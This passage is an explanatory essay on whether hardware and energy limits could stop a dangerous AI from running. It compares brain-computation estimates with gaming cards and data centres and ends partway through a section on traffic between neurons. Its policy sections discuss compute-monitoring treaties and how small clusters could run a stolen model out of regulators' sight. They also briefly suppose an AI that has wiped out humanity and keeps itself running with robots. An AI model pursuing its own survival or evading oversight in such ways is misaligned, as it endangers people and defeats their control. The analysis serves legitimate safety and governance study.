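# Do computing requirements stop a dangerous AI from being run? A comparison with the human brain

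## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Some people who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) could become dangerous point to the limited supply of chips and electricity needed to run it. They argue that an AI able to do serious harm would need more computation than anyone could supply or would pay for, and they often support this by comparing computers with the human brain.

Published answers differ widely. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, estimated a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of that year could run an AI with the scientific ability of John von Neumann, the twentieth-century mathematician, at human speed. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, concluded that an AI well beyond human intelligence would use far more electricity than the United States can generate. They disagree about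 how brains compute, and they also address different questions. Byrnes considers an AI equal to one very good scientist and allows programmers a few years to make the software efficient, while Stiefel and Coggan's main calculation is for a machine that outdoes all eight billion people together.

### The argument and its four blanks

Stripped down, the argument has three lines:

1. A dangerous AI needs at least R units of compute to run.
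2. Less than R is available.
3. So nobody can run a dangerous AI.

"Compute" means computing capacity or its use. The conclusion follows if both premises hold, but R has to be a true minimum. A machine that does the job proves that the compute it uses is enough, but a tenth of that might also be enough. Line 2 needs an upper limit on the compute people could obtain, in the same unit as R. Nobody can check either premise until the person making the argument has specified the task, who will carry it out, the price they will pay, and the date.

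R is meaningful only for a specified task, and how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how much compute it needs. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's example of chess, which seems to require the full use of human intelligence, but which a program can play much better than any human using far less computation than an insect's brain.

"Available" depends on who is asking. A leading AI company has millions of times the computing power of a person with a gaming PC.

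Similarly, a firm that wants to replace its staff with AI will stop when the AI costs more than the staff, but someone who wants to do one terrible thing once has no such limit. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, base much of their case on running costs, yet they concede that cost is irrelevant to a catastrophic task that an AI need perform only once. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, adds that a model often performs better when its user uses more compute on a problem, so a user might spend 1,000 times as much on a hard piece of mathematics as on an easy question. That is mostly too expensive for a business serving millions of customers, but someone who has stolen a model can afford it for help with a few steps towards a chemical or biological weapon.

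The date matters because both premises change over time. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and R falls as programmers find more efficient methods. Byrnes links the date to what researchers call a compute overhang, a stock of chips that accumulates before anyone knows how to build human-level AI. The later the method arrives, the more machines can run it at once. Byrnes gives this little weight because he estimates that suitable chips are already widespread.

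### Units and basic concepts

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as addition, on two numbers held in a computer. FLOP measure an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measure how fast a machine does it, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. Many writers use "FLOPS" for the speed and some use "flops" for either, so readers should check which is meant.

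The numbers are huge, so people compare them by orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, which is about the difference between walking at 5 kilometres per hour and driving through town at 50. An error of a factor of two hardly ever matters for a claim like this one, but an error of three orders of magnitude can reverse the answer.

Training is the computation that produces an AI model. Running the model, also called inference, is the computation it does each time someone uses it. As a human comparison, Byrnes says that raising a newborn into a competent engineer of 20 takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of that engineer's work. The first premise is about running a model, but people often mistakenly quote a training figure for R.

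Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Anyone who copies them onto suitable hardware can run the same model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the parameters of the top open-weight models, which anyone may download, at around 1 terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive.

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. "Unbreakable" might become "un", "break" and "able".

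Memory, measured in bytes, is how much data a chip can store. Memory bandwidth, measured in bytes per second, is how fast that data can reach the processor. If bandwidth is too low, even a fast processor sits idle while it waits for data. This is a common problem for AI chips. Byrnes cites an estimate that chips of about 2022 could do 10^15 low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes per second from memory. A FLOP/s figure on its own can therefore overstate how fast a chip will run a model.

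### From a gaming card to a data centre

The chip maker NVIDIA's top gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090, has a list price of $1,999, 32 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1.79 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090*. NVIDIA's current data-centre chip, the Rubin GPU, has 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, according to the company. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a kind of chip first made for games that now does most AI computation.) The chip's product line, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in one quarter, Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

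Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates its capacity at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100, an older NVIDIA chip that reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

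The number of bits matters because a chip does more operations per second on numbers stored with fewer bits. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 3,352 trillion operations per second for the gaming card. That figure is for 4-bit numbers and is "sparse", meaning that it includes operations on zeros that the chip skips. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists a sixteenth as much, 209.5 trillion, for 16-bit numbers with nothing skipped. Comparing one chip's sparse 4-bit figure with another chip's 16-bit figure therefore introduces an error of about an order of magnitude.

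The table uses 16-bit figures throughout. Its last column gives the time each machine would take to do 10^24 FLOP at its peak speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes this amount as the limit for training a new model. Real work runs below peak speed, so the true times are longer.

| Hardware | Peak FLOP/s | Power | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Source of the speed |
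|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 gaming card | 2.1 × 10^14 | 575 watts | 150 years | *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* |
| One Rubin GPU | 4 × 10^15 | about 2,500 watts, with its share of the data centre | 8 years | NVIDIA |
| Cluster of 40,000 Rubin GPUs | 1.6 × 10^20 | 100 megawatts | under 2 hours | NVIDIA |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.5 × 10^21 | about 946 megawatts | 11 minutes | Epoch AI |

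The power figure for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, which notes for comparison that the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The gaming card and Colossus 2 differ by a factor of about seven million.

### Three versions of the claim

People make the argument in three strengths, and evidence that sinks one may leave another afloat.

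The energy version of the claim is that a dangerous AI can't physically be run because nobody could power it. Stiefel and Coggan hold this view for present-day semiconductor chips, though they do not think such an AI is impossible in principle. If they are right, prices and treaties hardly matter. Byrnes cares how much hardware a human-level AI needs partly because some people dismiss the whole subject on the ground that such an AI would need impossibly large amounts of compute and electricity. A low enough R would remove that objection.

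The labour-cost version of the claim is that someone could run such an AI, but it would cost more than human workers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that by 2043 AI will do the equivalent of one person's work for less than $25 an hour. Because they give a price and a date, their claim is much easier to test than most. It is relevant to harm that comes from AI doing a large part of the world's work. Ord thinks the first human-level systems may cost more than the people they match, which would give policymakers and safety researchers some time to examine them before they changed society.

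Byrnes also asks whether an AI that had wiped out humanity could keep itself running by using robots to salvage parts and build more robots. It could not if controlling each robot took 10,000 high-end GPUs. An AI with any interest in its own survival would then have a motive to keep people alive.

In the monitoring version, dangerous AI is possible, but only in a few large data centres that governments can watch. Scher and colleagues rely on this when they argue that inspectors could verify a halt to AI development, because the chips are expensive and specialised and frontier work takes thousands of them. Their draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Large sites are hard to hide. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship data centre in Inner Mongolia has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus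 2. Byrnes's first reason to care about R is that a plan to prevent dangerous AI by regulation looks plausible if the AI needs thousands of high-end GPUs, and much less so if it needs one gaming PC.

Barnett, who also co-wrote the treaty proposal, describes a limit to the monitoring version of the claim. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run the trained model. Governments might therefore be able to stop people from training a dangerous model but not from running one that already exists.

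### What counts as dangerous

Byrnes argues that a fixed level of ability matters. He rejects the objection that safety depends instead on whether careful people have the larger AIs, since these will always outdo smaller ones. Whether an AI can help to make a pandemic doesn't depend on how strong other AIs are, and stronger ones protect people only if their owners use them for defence. He doubts that they would, given how little today's institutions do about risky research on viruses.

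That is a good reason to define danger by task. Barnett does so broadly. He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop a model that does, or if someone could modify it to do either. Because this definition covers so much, it gives no single R. Three narrower tasks can serve as test levels.

The network test is to break into a company's defended network. The damage may be limited to one company, but an attacker needs to succeed only once.

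To pass the scientist test, an AI must do original science as well as a top scientist. This is Byrnes's von Neumann standard, and he thinks one or a few such AIs could probably arrange the manufacture and release of a new deadly pandemic.

The humanity test requires a machine to outperform all of humanity at once. Stiefel and Coggan, who proposed it, set the threshold at three times the eight billion human brains now alive. They chose a factor of three because a human's brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Measured in brains, the threshold is more than ten billion times that of the scientist test. Even if no machine could pass the humanity test, a machine might still be able to start a pandemic.

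With the blanks filled in, the claim might be that in December 2026, no criminal group with $1 million for hardware can run an AI that passes the network test once. At list price, the group could buy 500 RTX 5090 cards, not counting the computers to put them in. Together the cards have a peak speed of 500 × 2.1 × 10^14, or about 10^17 FLOP/s, and 16 terabytes of memory, and they draw just under 290 kilowatts. If compute stops the group, R for the network test must be above roughly 10^17 FLOP/s, or the work must need more memory or faster links between cards than this hardware has. A single successful run on less hardware would refute the claim. For compute to stop a company that could use all of Colossus 2, R would have to be about four orders of magnitude higher.

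## Estimating the brain's computation from neurons and synapses

A top scientist's brain passes the scientist test, so people estimating R often start from a brain estimate. This is an estimate of the FLOP/s that would be enough to do what a human brain does.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate the brain's computation. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on the question. He puts most weight on the "mechanistic method" of counting the signals that pass between brain cells and estimating how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce their effects.

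### How neurons signal

The human brain has about 100 billion (10^11) neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron receives most of its signals on its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body. It sends signals along its axon, a long fibre that splits into many branches at the far end. Each branch meets another neuron at a junction called a synapse.

A neuron has a voltage across its outer membrane. When this voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down its axon to its synapses. There the spike can release chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross a tiny gap and push the next neuron's voltage toward or away from its threshold. The typical size of this push is the synapse's weight, and much of learning consists of changes in these weights.

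Carlsmith counts spikes through synapses, meaning each arrival of a spike at a synapse. A neuron with 1,000 outgoing synapses therefore adds 1,000 to the count each time it fires.

He leaves out most of the other chemistry inside a cell. He argues that processes inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right would be enough.

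### The multiplication

His formula has three terms:

Total FLOP/s = standard signalling + learning + other signalling

Standard signalling covers the effect of spikes at synapses and each neuron's "decision" whether to fire. The sums go as follows.

1. Spikes: 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.
2. Their effects: 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
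3. Firing decisions: 10^11 neurons × 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
4. Learning: up to 100 FLOP per spike through synapse, which gives anything from under 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
5. Other signalling: too little to change the total.

The three budgets add up to about three times each range, but Carlsmith rounds the total to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s because the inputs are so rough. The budgets aren't independent, so their similarity is little reason to be more confident in the total. Carlsmith says he started from 1 FLOP per spike through a synapse and then checked what a margin of one or two orders of magnitude would cover.

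He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Both are personal judgements that also draw on his other methods.

A range of four orders of magnitude runs from a fraction of one gaming card to a roomful of them, so it helps to know which inputs matter most. Starting values of 10^14 synapses, 1 spike per second and 10 FLOP per spike give 10^15 FLOP/s for the synapses. Changing one input at a time then shows how much each affects the estimate.

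### Synapse count

Using 10^15 synapses instead of 10^14 raises the estimate from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. The larger count follows from the top of the textbook range of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for an average neuron, since 10^11 neurons × 10,000 synapses per neuron is 10^15 synapses.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes objects that this estimate treats every neuron as a cortical pyramidal cell. Pyramidal cells are large neurons, the most studied in the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), and have thousands of synapses each. But about 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that helps control movement, and most of those are granule cells with comparatively few synapses.

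A quick check supports him. The cortex has 10 to 20 billion neurons, so even if each had 10,000 synapses, the total would be at most 2 × 10^14. The research group AI Impacts estimates the whole brain's total at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, so 10^15 is probably too high by a factor of three or more.

### Firing rate

Many older estimates of the brain's computation assume that every neuron fires about 100 times a second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this rate in 1998 and estimated 10^17 operations per second. Using 100 spikes per second instead of 1 also raises the starting figure of 10^15 FLOP/s to 10^17.

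Some neurons can fire that fast. Researchers who tested slices of human cortex found cells whose maximum rate averaged 338 spikes per second. But the calculation needs an average over all neurons at all times. Recordings from living brains suggest usual rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and even these may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

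Each spike uses energy, so the brain's energy supply provides a separate check on the firing rate. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie used it to estimate that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second. By his figures, an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body consumes. Carlsmith gives this evidence the most weight. He thinks 10 spikes per second is possible but unlikely, and 100 is too high. The firing rate is the first thing to check in a brain estimate of 10^16 or 10^17.

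### FLOP per spike

The simplest model treats a spike through a synapse as one addition, in which the computer adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. This takes 1 FLOP. Studies suggest that a synapse has few distinguishable strengths, in some cases only two, so Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough.

His high figure of 100 FLOP allows for complications. For example, the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allotted 40 FLOP to reproducing that curve. Using 100 FLOP instead of 10 raises the final estimate tenfold.

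Counting updates to idle synapses would raise the estimate much further. Carlsmith counts work only when a spike arrives, but many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, three or four orders of magnitude more than the number of spikes that arrive. Carlsmith treats skipping idle synapses as an engineering problem that better hardware can solve, and he says that much depends on this assumption.

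### Firing decisions

An estimate of the brain's computation needs to include the neurons themselves, even though there are at least a thousand times as many synapses. A program may have to work out 1,000 times a second whether a neuron fires, while each synapse receives a spike only about once a second or less, so the higher rate for neurons roughly cancels out their smaller number.

How much each check costs depends on the model of the neuron.

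| Model of a neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, a unit common in artificial networks, which passes on its total input if that is positive | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 | 1 millisecond | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of charged particles through the membrane | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | about 10^17 |

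Carlsmith takes the middle row as a reasonable default and thinks the bottom row is more than the job requires. Simple models have predicted the spikes of real neurons fairly well in some experiments. One predicted about 60% of a pyramidal cell's spikes and 82% of those of another type of cell. But many of these tests are easier than the real task, because experimenters often inject current straight into the body of a neuron in a dish, which bypasses whatever the dendrites do.

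Dendrites are a problem for simple models because they do more than pass signals along. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a combined effect larger or smaller than their sum. Dario Amodei, who was then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested why this might add little computation. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP and deciding on an output takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the neuron instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and does its own 10-FLOP calculation before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, the number of these branch calculations can't exceed the number of inputs, which caps the increase at a factor of about 11.

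The cap applies when a program updates every input at every step. If the estimate is based on spikes instead, 100 dendritic branches that each need a calculation every millisecond could still multiply the estimated computation by 100. Carlsmith regards dendrites as probably the largest uncertainty in this part of the estimate.

### Learning, glia and chemical signals

To estimate the computation needed for learning, Carlsmith looks at the rules researchers use to model it. The simplest rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, and take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. A more elaborate model, in which several quantities at each synapse interact at different speeds, might multiply the computation by anything from 2 to 30.

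Physical change in the brain is also slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Budgeting 100 FLOP per spike for learning would add 10^16 FLOP/s to the starting figure of 10^15. But if the brain updates the quantities behind learning every millisecond instead of at every spike, learning would require at least 10^17 FLOP/s.

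Glia, the brain's other cells, may process information too. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes detect when the animal's actions are having no effect and then change its behaviour. Better counts put the ratio of glia to neurons at about one to one, rather than the older, widely quoted ten to one. If modelling each glial cell took as much computation as modelling a neuron, including glia would less than double the total. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that glia do less processing.

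Chemical signals other than neurotransmitters strongly affect behaviour, but modelling them should take little computation. Many drift slowly through the space between cells and act on whole groups of neurons. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of neuropeptides, one class of these signals.

Carlsmith is less sure about leaving out electrical synapses, which pass current directly from one cell to another. They are rarer than chemical synapses, but a program might have to update them every millisecond. At that rate, they would have to be about 1,000 times rarer to make no difference to the estimate. He leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor, which is weaker evidence than a count would be.

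### The evidence for 10^21

The best-known evidence for a much higher figure comes from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) asked how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. They fed random patterns of spikes into a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, recorded its voltage and output spikes, and trained networks to predict both, millisecond by millisecond.

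Small networks failed, but one with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded. Given one moment when the cell fired and one when it didn't, this network would assign a higher chance of a spike to the first about 99% of the time. NMDA receptors are molecules at the synapse that respond to the voltage around them, so the effect of one input depends on its neighbours. When the team removed the receptors' effect from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units performed as well. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the necessary depth as five to eight layers.

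ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the brain research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, translates the result into 600 to 900 ordinary artificial neurons per cortical neuron. That may sound as if it raises a brain estimate less than a thousandfold. But most of the cost lies in the connections, as Carlsmith's calculation shows:

1. The first layer takes 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels, or 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition.
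2. The other six layers take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or another 3.4 million.
3. With two FLOP for each pair, repeated 1,000 times a second, one neuron needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s.
4. For 10^11 neurons, that is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

This is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's main range. He thinks it may indicate hidden complexity but gives it limited weight, partly because it was a single new result. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, since a better search might find a smaller one that works.

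*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller model trained on the same data, with slowly fading internal memories somewhat like those of a real cell. It reached the same standard of spike prediction with about 53,000 parameters, compared with about 10 million in the original network. A version that grouped neighbouring synapses into branches needed only about 8,000.

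If each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, 10 million parameters per neuron give the original estimate of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. With 8,000 parameters per neuron, the estimate is 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so a better choice of model lowers it by about three orders of magnitude.

Even that estimate multiplies the computation of a pyramidal cell by the total number of neurons, the same mistake that inflates the synapse count. Counting just the cortex's neurons, of which there are at most 20 billion, gives about 3 × 10^17, which is only about three times the top of Carlsmith's range. The remaining neurons would add something, and a few of them, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, are elaborate too.

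The study also doesn't show whether the brain uses all this detail. Carlsmith notes that a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does, even though predicting one may take a supercomputer. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a single living neuron a task that their network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. The simulated cell may also leave out things that real cells do, in which case an estimate based on even a perfect imitation of it would be too low.

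A more recent experiment gives some reason to think that the complexity of real neurons is useful. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built whole networks from an adapted version of the 2023 model. They held the total number of parameters fixed and varied how many neurons shared them. On a test of predicting Wikipedia text, networks with neurons of intermediate complexity did best. When they quadrupled the number of parameters, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. However, the experiment did not measure brains, and it does not change any of the inputs to Carlsmith's formula.

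### The case for 10^14

Byrnes keeps Carlsmith's method but picks the low end of each input. He uses 10^14 synapses. He thinks the average firing rate is nearer 0.1 than 1 spike per second, because the neurons that fire fastest are small and so should count for less in an average over synapses. He allows 1 FLOP per spike, partly because one paper models the dendrites of pyramidal cells as doing little more than simple logic (ANDs and ORs). This gives him 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

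He would then cut the figure by a further factor of perhaps 100, arguing that programmers who understood the brain's methods could use them directly instead of simulating the cells that carry them out. He admits that he doesn't justify the size of this factor. In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 generally ran at 3 megahertz, but a programmer who wrote a faithful emulator of it struggled to get it to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is 1,000 times as fast. Less exact emulators had played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

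Carlsmith makes a similar point about his own method. Someone who didn't understand NVIDIA's V100 chip might count one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle and estimate that it performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It performs about 10^14. Chips and brains differ too much for that ratio to apply to brains, but the example shows that counting parts can greatly overestimate computation. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he writes that he finds the arguments for lower figures more compelling than those for higher ones.

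Byrnes presents 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound, without the reduction by a factor of 100. It is less conservative than it looks, because his multiplication doesn't count firing decisions separately. According to Carlsmith's table, the Izhikevich model of the neuron alone would take about 10^15 FLOP/s. 10^14 would be enough only if a simpler neuron model sufficed or if using the brain's methods directly saved at least a factor of ten. Both are plausible, but counting spikes doesn't establish either.

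### The estimates in gaming cards

Dividing each figure by the RTX 5090's peak speed of 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s shows how much hardware is at stake, leaving memory aside.

| Assumptions | FLOP/s | RTX 5090 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Every input at its lowest | 10^13 | one twentieth of a card |
| 10^14 synapses, 1 spike per second, 1 FLOP per spike | 10^14 | half a card |
| The level that is more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 5 |
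| Top of the main range | 10^17 | about 480 |
| The 8,000-parameter model for every neuron | 1.6 × 10^18 | about 7,600 |
| The seven-layer network for every neuron | 2 × 10^21 | about 9.5 million |

The criminal group with $1 million and 500 cards would have enough raw speed for the estimates in the first four rows. Matching the last estimate would take more raw speed than all of Colossus 2 has.

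## Checking the brain estimate by other methods

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s comes from counting spikes and synapses, and it depends on guesses about which details of a neuron matter. Other methods start from different evidence. Researchers have scaled up the computing a program needs to imitate part of the brain, used the brain's power supply to set an upper limit, converted the rate of communication between neurons into a measure of computer performance, and estimated the computing needed to copy a whole brain in detail.

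### Scaling up from the retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About 100 million light-sensitive cells feed two more layers, the last of which sends spikes to the brain along the roughly one million fibres of the optic nerve. Neuroscientists understand the retina better than most of the brain because they can control the light that enters it and record the spikes it sends out.

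The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation the retina does from his experience of programming robots to see. He assumed the retina detects edges and motion in small patches of the image, with one patch for each fibre of the optic nerve. In his programs, each detection took about 100 calculations. He allowed ten detections a second in each patch because people can't tell images apart when they arrive faster than that.

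10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 times per second = 10^9 calculations per second

The next step is to scale the retina estimate up to the whole brain, and the scaling factor depends on what one measures. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, uses about 4,000 times as much energy, and has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Moravec preferred weight and volume and rounded the factor to 100,000, which gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. Estimates of the retina's weight also differ, with Moravec putting it at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar at 0.4 grams. Using all these measures, Carlsmith gets a range of 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second.

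The weak point is that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash doesn't come, and adapts to changes in brightness.

Newer models avoid listing the retina's tasks. Researchers train a deep network to predict when individual retinal cells will fire in response to natural images. Carlsmith worked out the cost of two of these networks:

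- Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained theirs on salamander retinas. Predicting 2,500 cells at once would take about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^7 per cell. For a million cells, that is 10^13 FLOP/s.
- Batty and colleagues used primate retinas. Their network takes about 10^5 FLOP for each step of 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 10^8 FLOP/s. If each cell needs its own network, a million cells take 10^14 FLOP/s.

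Multiplying by the same factors of 10^3 to 10^6 gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

These figures depend heavily on how many cells share a network. Most of the salamander network's computation is in its first layer, which serves every cell. A typical experiment models only 5 to 15 cells, and dividing the computation among so few gives about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell, 200 times the figure above. However, the networks may be much larger than necessary. Carlsmith points out that some programs that recognise objects in larger, full-colour images use about the same number of FLOP/s, and they probably do some of the retina's processing as well.

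He treats the higher range as weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10^17 FLOP/s. The two retina estimates may differ partly because Moravec estimated the computation needed for a visual task, while the networks reproduce the timing of spikes.

It's also unclear whether the retina is typical of brain tissue. It probably changes less with learning than the rest of the brain does, and it has fewer feedback loops, so it may do less computation than the same amount of average brain tissue. Moravec argued that it might do more, because vision matters so much that evolution may have packed extra computation into the retina.

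### Scaling up from the visual cortex

Carlsmith compares the visual cortex, which handles sight, with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier (a program that labels the main object in a picture). The program's top five guesses include the right label about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person's do. It takes about 10^9 FLOP per image, so it needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to match the human rate of ten images a second.

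Two findings give some reason to compare image classifiers with the visual cortex. The early layers of the classifiers contain edge detectors like those in the primary visual cortex, where the cortex begins processing images. In one experiment, a model built on an image classifier accounted for about half of the explainable variation in the firing of neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex.

Estimating the brain's computation from the classifier's requires guessing what share of the brain does the classifier's job and how much bigger the classifier would have to be to do that job as well as people do.

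| Case | Share of the brain doing this job | Increase needed in the classifier | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

In the middle case, for example, 10^10 FLOP/s × 100 ÷ 0.1% = 10^15 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith says he made these inputs up. The visual cortex does much more than label pictures, and in mice its activity also reflects the animal's own movements. The share may not have a true value, and Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. The result also depends on which program is used, because one that locates each object in the picture as well as labeling it takes about 300 times as much computation per image.

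The researcher Eric Drexler made similar comparisons with speech recognition and translation, which gave 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith takes the visual-cortex figures as a weak sign that his main range isn't far too low.

### The energy ceiling

The brain runs on about 20 watts. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, now called the Landauer limit, so the power supply limits how many bits a brain can erase each second.

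1. A stored bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one.
2. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. It equals k × ln(number of arrangements), where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Halving the number of arrangements lowers the entropy by k × ln 2.
3. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, this means giving off at least k × T × ln 2 of heat.
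4. Body temperature is about 310 kelvin, so the minimum is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.
5. A supply of 20 joules per second ÷ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit = about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

The result, close to 10^22 bit erasures per second, is an upper limit and doesn't show how far below it the brain operates. The same calculation gives the same answer for a 20-watt light bulb in a hot room, even though a bulb does no computing.

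*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives a rough estimate of the gap between the brain's energy efficiency and the Landauer limit. If the brain performs 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second on 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule. The Landauer limit at 300 kelvin would allow 3.5 × 10^20 bit operations per joule, at least 70,000 times as many. Sharma notes that the comparison is rough because one FLOP involves many bit operations. By Carlsmith's figures, an ideal 20-watt computer could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s if it worked with 8-bit numbers, but only about 10^19 FLOP/s with today's multiplier circuit designs.

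Those figures limit what a conventional computer could do on the brain's power, but they aren't a strict limit on the computing needed to match the brain, because some calculations need not erase any information. For example, splitting a number into its two prime factors loses no information, since multiplying the factors gives the number back. Yet finding the factors can take a great many FLOP. If the brain worked in a similar way, matching it might take more FLOP than the number of bits the brain erases.

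Several experts told Carlsmith that the true requirement is probably orders of magnitude below the number of bits the brain erases. But one expert, Michael Frank, thought the brain might use some processes that erase almost no bits. Carlsmith agrees with the majority, though he finds their arguments about the brain's hardware more convincing than those based on Landauer's principle alone.

### Traffic between neurons

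Traversed edges per second (TEPS) is one measure of how well a computer moves data around. It is the rate at which the computer follows links between points in a large network. In the brain, one spike through a synapse counts as one traversed edge.

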